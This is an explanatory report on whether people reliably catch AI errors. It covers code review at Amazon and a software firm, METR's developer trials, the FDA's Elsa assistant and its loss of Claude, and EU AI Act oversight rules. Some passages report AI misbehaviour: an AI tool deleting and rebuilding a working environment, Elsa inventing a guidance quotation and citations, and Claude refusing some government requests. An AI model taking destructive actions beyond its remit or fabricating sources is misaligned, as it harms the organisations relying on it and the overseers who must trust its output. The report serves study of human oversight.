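There is a reasonable case for senior sign-off, because an engineer who recently joined a team may not know that a wiki page is out of date, while a senior colleague might spot the mistake at once. But to justify the rule, Amazon would need to know whether AI-assisted changes cause more harm than others, and whether senior engineers would catch the faulty ones.

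A count of incidents that involved AI can't show whether AI-assisted changes are riskier than others unless the share of all changes that involved AI is also known. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times counted four severe incidents in one week. If AI played a part in one of the four and in a quarter of all changes, AI-assisted changes would look as risky as the rest. If engineers made 90% of changes with AI, the same count would make AI-assisted changes look much safer. But with only four incidents, the 95% confidence interval for AI's share of incidents runs from about 1% to 81%, so that week's outages can't support either conclusion.

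The number of outages also depends on how many changes are made. If AI doubles the number of changes and each is as risky as before, outages double too. Amazon told The Register, in *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it gave no data. That could be true of each change even if AI had increased the total number of outages. Job cuts are another possible cause. Some engineers blamed them for a rise in urgent incidents, according to the Financial Times, though Amazon disputes this.

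The company would also have to define an AI-assisted change. In the incident that Amazon acknowledges, an engineer acted on bad advice, and Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company's reply, argues that AI still contributed. A rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered this incident, while a rule for every change made after consulting an AI tool would depend on engineers to report what they had read.

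Sign-off also works only if the tool cannot make changes without it. According to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let an AI tool called Kiro make changes in December 2025, and it deleted and rebuilt a working environment, which interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. The division publicly disputed that AI was to blame, GeekWire reported. Limits on what a tool or an engineer can change at once would reduce the damage even when no reviewer notices the mistake. Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident supports such limits, because the company said its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have.

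### A company where the number of changes doubled

A sign-off rule depends on senior engineers having time to read the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect on reviewers when a mid-sized software company set out to merge more code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

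| Measure | Earlier level | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI didn't necessarily cause all of the increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they began using AI, then compared that with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

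The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. By a rough calculation from these figures, about nine times as many changes as before received no human review.

Human review declined for both AI-assisted and other changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those the company had labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result across 224 organisations. Human reviewers looked at a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points,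 but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. A few very prolific contributors may therefore explain the gap better than the use of AI does.

With numbers like these, a senior sign-off rule could fail. Suppose a senior engineer is responsible for eight junior ones, each of whom opens 44.3 pull requests a month, 90% of them with AI (about the share that carried the AI label at He's company by the end). At 15 minutes each, signing off on the AI-assisted ones would take about 80 hours a month, or half of the senior engineer's working time. At the earlier rate of 21.2 pull requests, it would have taken about 38 hours. She would have to delay the changes, give up other work or approve some without reading them properly. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer has argued that human approval breaks down under repetition.

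### Does a flat revert rate show that review held up?

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one. A company could take this as evidence that reviewers were still catching the important mistakes. But the revert rate depends on more than the reviewers:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious defect × share of those defects that review misses × share of the missed defects that someone later reverts

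Suppose, in an invented example, that 10% of changes have a serious defect, review misses 40% of those, and engineers later revert half of the defective changes it missed. The revert rate is then 2% of all changes. If review starts missing 60% but engineers revert only a third of what it missed, the revert rate is still 2%, although review's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 40%. Engineers may well revert less often when AI makes it quick to write a fix instead.

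The study's other figures leave this possibility open. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold, so there were more reverts even though their share fell. Pull requests that fixed bugs had grown 2.6-fold, but the team couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones from AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. However, this check covered only fixes by the same developer and didn't trace which files they altered.

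The merge rate is even less informative, because a reviewer who approves everything raises it. He et al. describe it as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that their measures miss outages, many defects and code that is hard to maintain.

Quality may also have held up even if people caught fewer errors, because the AI reviewers may have caught more or the AI may have written better code. That would be good for customers, but it wouldn't show that engineers could still catch errors the AI reviewers miss. To measure that, the company could ask engineers to re-read a random sample of merged changes without knowing the first verdict, or plant errors in changes that can't reach customers.

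### Is seniority the right dividing line?

Job grade is only a rough guide to who needs a second check, though it is easy to look up. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared contributors to open-source projects by how much of the code they "owned", a measure of their involvement in it. AI-assisted changes by contributors with little ownership got faster approval and less scrutiny than those by core members, and took less than a day to merge on average. Changes that low-ownership contributors wrote without AI took longer to merge. These contributors may have used AI for easier tasks, but the pattern supports extra review for people who don't know the code, whatever their grade.

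A senior engineer can also be new to a particular system. In He's study, managers' output rose the most when they started using AI, by about 86%, probably because many had written little code before. A rule that applied only to junior and mid-level staff would exempt these managers. The mammography experiments also showed that experience does not reliably keep reviewers from being misled by wrong AI output.

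An organisation could instead require a second review when the author hasn't worked on the system before, or when a mistake could affect many customers. The reported 90-day reset took the latter approach, which also limits the reviewers' workload because the number of critical systems doesn't grow with the number of AI-assisted changes.

### Randomly assigning AI by task

He and colleagues had to compare developers who chose when to use AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem in a 2025 trial by deciding at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers described each task to the researchers before the draw and recorded how long the task took. Sixteen developers with an average of five years' experience took part, according to Fortune, and a participant's essay on domenic.me gives the number of tasks as 246.

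Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. Developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to a condition, so they couldn't save easy tasks for one of them. They expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they knew well.

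METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Neither estimate is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

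Suppose, for example, that AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 60% on another 40 of equal length. The average saving is 30%. If developers hold back from the trial 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only about 17%. Randomisation is still fair for the remaining tasks, but they no longer represent the developers' work.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without it. This is a more serious problem because the tasks completed with and without AI are no longer comparable. If developers gave up on the hardest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their recorded times hard to interpret.

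METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much. Asking developers directly is a poor substitute for measuring the speed-up. TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem* reports that technical staff in METR's May 2026 survey believed AI had roughly doubled their value to their organisations. The developers in the first trial had also felt sure that AI would help them.

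### Collecting evidence before the tool is a habit

The best time to run a comparison is when people first get a tool, because few of them object to working without it. An organisation that can't train everyone at once could choose at random which teams start first and compare them with those still waiting. Later, it could still order employees to do some work unaided, but they might resent it, postpone difficult tasks or use AI privately. Reluctance to give up a tool doesn't prove that people have lost skill, as the doctors in the colonoscopy studies may have, but it makes any loss harder to measure.

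METR's remaining options all involve a compromise. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would be less like their real work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial would reduce the problem of developers choosing which tasks to submit, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

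Random assignment by task may suit checkers better than developers. Court reviewers and nurses usually take the next item from a queue, so they have less opportunity to hold back items they want AI help with. The trial would have to record errors caught and false alarms as well as time, METR's main measure.

A company like Amazon could also test a sign-off rule after its staff had become used to AI, because nobody would have to give up the tool. All AI-assisted changes by junior staff would go through ordinary review, and a randomly chosen half would also need senior sign-off. Severe outages are too rare to compare between the two groups, but less serious defects may be common enough. If 2% of changes normally caused a defect that needed an urgent fix, and senior sign-off halved that rate, the test would need about 2,300 changes per group, according to the sample-size formula in the section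 on police reports. At the output in He's study, 200 developers would produce that many in about two weeks.

Such a short test could make the rule look better than it is. Senior engineers would have only half of the changes to sign off, giving them twice as much time for each as under the full rule, and a two-week trial might end before they grew tired of reviewing. The company would also need to apply the full rule to some randomly chosen teams for several months and compare their defects and delays with those of the other teams.

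## Drug reviewers at the FDA: a tool granted, withdrawn and restored

In March 2026, thousands of US health officials, including some at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lost access to one of their AI tools within days because its maker and the Pentagon were in a dispute over a contract.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. FDA reviewers, who include doctors, statisticians and chemists, read the company's study reports, reanalyse data and look for problems that the company overlooked or played down. They also check plans for clinical trials. A reviewer who asks a language model to summarise a study report has to check both the company's work and the model's summary. If the summary leaves out a serious side effect, she may never notice it.

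### A launch judged by speed

In June 2025 the FDA gave all its staff Elsa, an AI assistant built on Anthropic's language model Claude. In its launch announcement, the agency described Elsa as a tool to help employees, from scientific reviewers to investigators, work more efficiently. The agency wanted Elsa to speed up scientific reviews and checks of trial plans, and to help choose sites for inspection.

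The agency had first run a pilot with scientific reviewers. In May it declared the pilot a success and told all its centers to start adopting AI by the end of June, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025). The public evidence from the pilot was praise for the AI's speed. According to Regulatory Focus (2025), Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said a reviewer had told him that two to three days of work now took six minutes. Makary laughed and clapped as he discussed the first AI-assisted review on the agency's podcast and said, "The scientific reviewer loved it," according to McKay's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (2025).

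Nobody can check days of work in six minutes. If the reviewer then spent a day comparing Elsa's output with the original documents, he saved only a day or two. If he didn't, we don't know what he missed. The FDA's announcements don't report how many errors Elsa made, how many reviewers caught, or how well reviewers did on the same files without Elsa.

Staff soon reported that Elsa made things up. In NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, a July 2025 news article, an FDA reviewer says Elsa seemed to quote an FDA guidance document that didn't exist. The quotation was "believable enough that my colleagues went to look for it". Another employee asked for a reference in a statute and got a broken link. CNN had reported that Elsa cited studies that don't exist. Medical Economics repeats one reviewer's warning to BioSpace that "anything you don't have time to double-check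 is unreliable."

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", meaning they invent things, and that the FDA had therefore added "guardrails, disclaimers, and trainings". The spokesperson also said that Elsa had "markedly improved efficiencies" during and after the pilot.

Neither the complaints, which come from a few anonymous employees, nor the department's reply shows how often Elsa went wrong. The trial in Pakistan with physicians trained in AI suggests that training is a weak safeguard.

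An invented guidance document is also one of the easier errors to catch, because anyone who looks for it finds nothing. After that experience, the reviewer who spoke to NOTUS stopped using Elsa for letters that cite guidance. A side effect missing from a summary is harder to notice because nothing in the summary points to it, and a reviewer could overlook such omissions for months.

The harm from an undetected error depends on the task. Makary told CNN that most staff were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings, although the agency had promoted it for scientific reviews. The FDA later reported that more than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily. That suggests staff found it useful, but not that they caught its mistakes. Most doctors in the simulation with patient messages also trusted the AI's drafts but missed most of the faulty ones.

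### Losing Claude over a weekend

In December 2025, HHS also gave all its employees direct access to Claude, two months after it had given them ChatGPT. The deputy secretary suggested that they "ask both and compare the responses", FedScoop reported. This is an easy way to find errors that only one of the models makes, but it misses errors they share. FDA reviewers could now use Claude through either the department's service or Elsa.

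Meanwhile, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

News reports differ on how long agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, report that the president gave the Pentagon six months and told most other agencies to stop immediately. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* and FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describe a six-month phase-out for agencies in general.

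AI leaders at HHS received notice less than an hour after the president's post, according to a screenshot that The Hill obtained. On Monday 2 March, the department told employees that they could no longer log in to Claude and should move their work to other approved tools. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available.

An agency leader told The Hill that employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and that some people lost theirs. But FedScoop reported that an HHS official had said in an email that Friday that the department would preserve users' history. When employees regained access after a court order in March, they also got back their earlier conversations, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*. Much of the work may therefore have been only temporarily inaccessible. That would still have disrupted anyone in the middle of a task, and people who thought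 their work was lost may have redone it.

The department treated software built on Claude differently. In another email that Monday, it called the shutdown temporary and told its divisions to identify which systems depended on Claude and what could replace it, but not to change those systems yet. Elsa continued to run on Claude for the time being. In a banner on an internal website, the FDA announced that Gemini would become Elsa's primary model and encouraged staff to start exploring it.

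One FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude had "no substitute" for serious scientific work such as study reviews. The employee said the decision, "if confirmed", would "wipe out 18 months of efforts", including a year spent training reviewers to write prompts. Elsa had existed for only nine months, so the 18 months must include earlier work or be a loose estimate. Even so, withdrawing a model wastes some of the effort people put into learning to work with it, because saved chats don't preserve all of that knowledge.

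Other agencies seem to have had less trouble. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 engineers had easily moved to other coding tools. The Office of Personnel Management had barely started using Claude. The State Department's chatbot ran on several models, so officials could remove Claude without shutting the chatbot down. None of these agencies told FedScoop that it had tested whether employees caught as many errors with the replacements.

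### The stated reasons

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service. In court, the government argued that the company might keep hidden access to its models after delivery. It also argued that officials couldn't trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the Pentagon feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

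Anthropic said it had asked for two narrow limits and could not "in good conscience" give them up. In its lawsuits, it argued that the government was unlawfully retaliating against it for its public position, and that the exclusion was arbitrary and unconstitutional.

Neither side's reported arguments concerned drug review. A military planner might reasonably avoid a model that could refuse an order, but an FDA reviewer needs to know whether she will miss more side effects with Claude or with Gemini, and the dispute produced no evidence about that.

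### Two courts, two results

In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the government's actions while the case continued. HHS then restored its employees' access to Claude. It's unclear whether Claude also returned to Elsa, because TechRadar's report covers only the department's own service.

On 27 August, Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic and made the block permanent. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it the notice and chance to respond that the Constitution requires. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that she also found the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk "arbitrary and capricious" because the Pentagon had not followed its established process. She didn't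 order anyone to use Claude, and wrote that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The ruling was of limited help to HHS staff. Lin also decided a claim about individual agencies' orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic won that claim against eight agencies but lost it against HHS because the record didn't establish that the department had made a final decision, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. HHS had described its shutdown as temporary. A withdrawal can therefore disrupt thousands of people's work for weeks without being final enough for a court to overturn it on this ground.

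However, Anthropic lost a separate challenge to another Pentagon order, which excluded the company under a 2018 law on federal supply chains. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that order by two votes to one.

The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority therefore didn't require hostile intent. The dissenting judge would have required it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

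The courts also disagreed about notice, although the cases arose from the same events. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, according to The Next Web's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had skipped procedures that the law requires before an exclusion, but the majority considered the error harmless.

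Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In the California case, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action after the permanent injunction. The D.C. ruling applies to the Pentagon and its contractors, so it doesn't stop the FDA from using Claude.

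Both cases were about what the government owed Anthropic, so neither court had to decide what HHS owed the employees who used Claude or the patients who depend on their reviews.

### Why a new model needs its own test

An agency that is free to change suppliers still needs to know how the change affects its reviewers. They may have learned where the old model tends to make mistakes, like the reviewer who stopped trusting Elsa with guidance documents. The new model may make mistakes elsewhere.

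In the hypothetical example below, reviewers check 1,000 summaries from each model. The old model often makes up references, so the reviewers have learned to look references up. The new model makes up fewer references but leaves out more side effects, and the reviewers keep checking the same way. They catch 90% of the made-up references and 40% of the omissions.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
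| Invented references | 40 | 10 |
| Invented references caught | 36 | 9 |
| Missing side effects | 10 | 25 |
| Missing side effects caught | 4 | 10 |
| All errors | 50 | 35 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 54% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 10 | 16 |

The new model makes 30% fewer errors, but 60% more errors get past the reviewers. A test of the two models without the reviewers would have favoured the new one. If the reviewers later learned to catch 70% of the missing side effects, eight or nine errors would get through, which is fewer than with the old model. The harm might be temporary, and the agency could shorten it by telling reviewers at the start what the new model tends to get wrong.

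The FDA may have changed more than the model when it switched Elsa from Claude to Gemini. Elsa searches the agency's documents and gives the model the passages it finds. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) claims that Elsa's developers had tuned this search and the standard prompts to Claude. If so, Elsa might do worse with Gemini at first, even if Gemini is just as good a model. The column comes from outside the agency, so it isn't proof of how Elsa works. The FDA also moved Elsa to Google's cloud. It had been running on Amazon's, according to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026).

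For a time Elsa offered both models, so the FDA had a good opportunity to compare them. The agency could have taken copies of finished applications, planted errors in the AI's summaries and randomly assigned each reviewer to one of the models. By the sample-size formula from the section on police reports, detecting a fall as large as the one in the example would take at least about 50 planted errors per model. Six months would probably have been long enough for that. A third group working without AI would have provided the same kind of unaided baseline that hospitals need for colonoscopy aids.

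The FDA already asks something similar of companies. Makers of AI medical devices who want advance approval for software changes have to explain how they will test those changes. The FDA's own staff were encouraged to explore Gemini, which would help them learn to use it but wouldn't measure what share of its errors they catch.

### Elsa 4.0

In May 2026 the agency launched Elsa 4.0, which can write documents, analyse data and search the web. It also began connecting Elsa to a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data, so that staff don't have to upload documents for each chat. This should save time, but when Elsa searches for study reports itself, reviewers also have to check whether it missed any, because they no longer choose which documents it has.

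The FDA says that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". It doesn't report how well they do this or how long it takes. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that it was still unclear how often Elsa invents citations or misrepresents findings.

The announcement doesn't name the underlying model either. The banner from March and the move to Google's cloud both suggest that it is Gemini. But the agency's public statements don't make clear which models Elsa uses as of December 2026, or whether Claude is one of them.

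The FDA has since given more people responsibility for its AI. In September it created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. In November it announced that staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews and that two councils oversee its use, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). Either the deputy commissioner or the council for internal operations could order a test of how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch.

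No such measure appears to be public. The FDA's announcements and the news reports contain none from before Elsa's launch, from its first months of use, from the weeks when HHS staff had no access to Claude, or from the period after Gemini arrived. The agency may have internal results, but without them nobody outside can tell whether granting, withdrawing or replacing Claude made drug reviews safer or more dangerous.

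### Notice, time and reasons

In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that an agency should identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and record its reasons before it imposes an exclusion. They said the Pentagon reversed this order, because the defense secretary announced the label four days before he issued the formal determination. Although the officials meant these steps for national security decisions, the steps would also suit the withdrawal of a checking aid. The agency would then also assess which errors people might miss without the aid.

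The reason for a withdrawal should also determine how much notice users get. At the Michigan hospital, nurses were struggling with too many sepsis alerts, so every day of delay prolonged the problem. If Claude had been leaking companies' confidential drug data, HHS would have been right to cut it off within the hour. But a dispute about weapons and surveillance didn't make Claude's study summaries any less accurate. Elsa also kept using Claude, which suggests that officials saw no immediate danger in it.

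HHS may have felt it had to obey the president at once, especially if it read his order as O'Brien and Toropin did. Even then, it could have stopped new queries and let people open and copy their old work for a few weeks.

More time would also have helped reviewers who were partway through an application. A reviewer who switches models then has one part of the file summarised by Claude and the rest by Gemini, and the two may leave out different things. With a transition period, she could finish with the old model, or at least learn what to look for in the new one's summaries.

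A useful notice would therefore give the date, the reason, the replacement and its known faults, and explain how to save prompts and outputs. The agency should also keep the outputs so it can use the old model's mistakes to test reviewers working with the new one.

### When nobody can give notice

Sometimes an organisation loses a model before it can warn its staff. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. FedScoop reports that the administration claimed the models' security restrictions could be bypassed, endangering national security. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. The models went offline. Anthropic and the government agreed on guardrails within weeks, and CBS News' *Anthropic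 says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the company announced the end of the restrictions on 30 June.

Customers could do little except wait. Monitoring the models' performance wouldn't have warned them, because the restrictions weren't caused by a drop in performance. The negotiations were between Anthropic and the government, so customers had no obvious way to contest the outcome. An organisation can prepare for such a loss by keeping a second model available, as the State Department did, or by making sure its staff can work without a model. It should test that fallback with its own staff in advance, because they may miss more of a second model's errors even while it keeps the service running.

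## Legal duties and the burden of proof

The lawsuits over Claude were about what the US government owed Anthropic, including notice and reasons. The European Union's AI Act deals more with the people who check an AI's output. The Act's definitions, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), distinguish providers, who develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, from deployers, the organisations that use it.

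The duties in this section apply to high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these are either AI systems in certain products that need an outside safety assessment, or AI systems for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and to halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

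The Article requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is weak protection, since warnings didn't stop fact-checkers in the DeepMind study from following the AI's wrong verdicts. A regulator could argue that people who miss most of a system's errors aren't overseeing it "effectively", but the Article sets no minimum catch rate and no test.

The EU AI Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration or border control where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

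Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if it poses a risk, inform the relevant parties and suspend its use, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). People have a right to know when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

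The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. That duty covers workers who will be "subject to" the system, which may not include those who only use it to check claims. It applies only when an employer introduces a system, so the same paragraph of the article does not require employers to warn staff before taking a checking aid away.

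### Later dates and missing guidance

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make certain older systems comply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

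The European Commission's 2026 guidelines don't explain how to test human oversight. In the May draft, the Commission covers only which systems are high-risk and promises further guidelines on providers' and deployers' duties. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, cover transparency. A European standard that includes human oversight was still being developed in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI authority. AESIA's own non-binding measures for keeping overseers alert include "forced error", which sounds much like the planted errors that airports use.

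### A second AI in a benefits office

Suppose an AI system at a benefits office proposes granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker reads the claimant's file and then approves or changes the proposal. The office then gives caseworkers a second AI that summarises the first one's proposals and reasons, in the hope that caseworkers will find errors faster.

The summariser is an AI system under the Act, but whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning what its provider says it is for. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that human involvement does not affect the classification under the draft guidelines. The summariser can therefore be high-risk even though a caseworker makes the final decision.

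The vendor might rely on Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that don't pose a significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the vendor would have to document its reasoning in advance, and systems that profile people don't qualify. A tool that only shortens text might qualify. One that comments on whether a claimant's income looks plausible probably wouldn't, because automatically evaluating someone's finances is a form of profiling. It's also doubtful that the summary is preparatory if caseworkers stop reading the file and decide from the summary.

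How the summariser reaches the office also affects who is responsible for it.

| How the office gets the summariser | Is it high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor sells it for benefits decisions | Probably, unless the exemption applies | The vendor |
| The office uses a general chatbot whose provider has clearly ruled out such uses | Probably, once the office uses it this way | The office, because it changed the intended purpose |
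| The first AI's vendor adds it as a feature | The first AI already is | The vendor, which may need a new assessment of the whole system |

In the last case, a new assessment depends on whether the feature is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The requirements include human oversight, so a feature that changes what caseworkers read could affect compliance even if the first AI's proposals stay the same.

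If the summariser is a separate product, it is less clear who must reassess oversight of the first AI. That AI's provider designed the oversight measures but may not know that the summariser exists. The office can organise its staff as it chooses, provided it carries out those measures. If the provider's instructions tell caseworkers to read the file and they now read only the summary, the office is no longer following the instructions. If the instructions don't mention other tools, the office could add the summariser without breaking them.

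Article 27 gives the office a more definite duty. Public bodies must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must describe human oversight. If the description goes out of date, they must update it. The office would therefore have to record that caseworkers now use summaries, but not how many errors caseworkers catch when using them.

These provisions do not require anyone to measure that. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a year and the first AI gets 400 of them wrong. Caseworkers who read the files catch 240 of these errors, or 60%. With the summariser, they catch 80% of the errors visible in the summary but only 20% of the rest.

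The caseworkers' catch rate rises to 68% (272 errors) if the summaries reveal 80% of the errors, and falls to 50% (200 errors) if they reveal only half. In either case, the office could have a stop button, trained staff and up-to-date paperwork. California's law on police reports doesn't require a measured catch rate either, but it does make agencies keep the AI's first draft, so that somebody could calculate one.

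The office may also withdraw the summariser after a few years. If caseworkers have lost the habit of reading files by then, they may no longer be able to oversee the first AI effectively. The duty to suspend a risky system could then apply to the first AI, even though the office withdrew only the summariser.

### What data-protection authorities add

Claimants could also challenge poor checking under EU data-protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. If a caseworker approves every proposal without reading it, a claimant could argue that the AI alone made the decision.

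The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes further into what makes checking work, although it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

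Poland's employment service failed the third condition. It used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. On intentions, the EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than discriminatory ones and tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

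The EDPS recommends regular outside audits that also check how much staff depend on the AI. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence of their catch rate. If caseworkers in the benefits office overrode 5% of proposals, they would override 500 a year. Those 500 could include all 400 errors, or only about 20 if the caseworkers chose at random. An auditor can tell the difference only by checking which proposals were wrong.

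The paper also supports occasionally planting errors in what reviewers check, and describes a proposal by the researcher Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Publishing these results would provide the missing number, but the proposal is only a recommendation.

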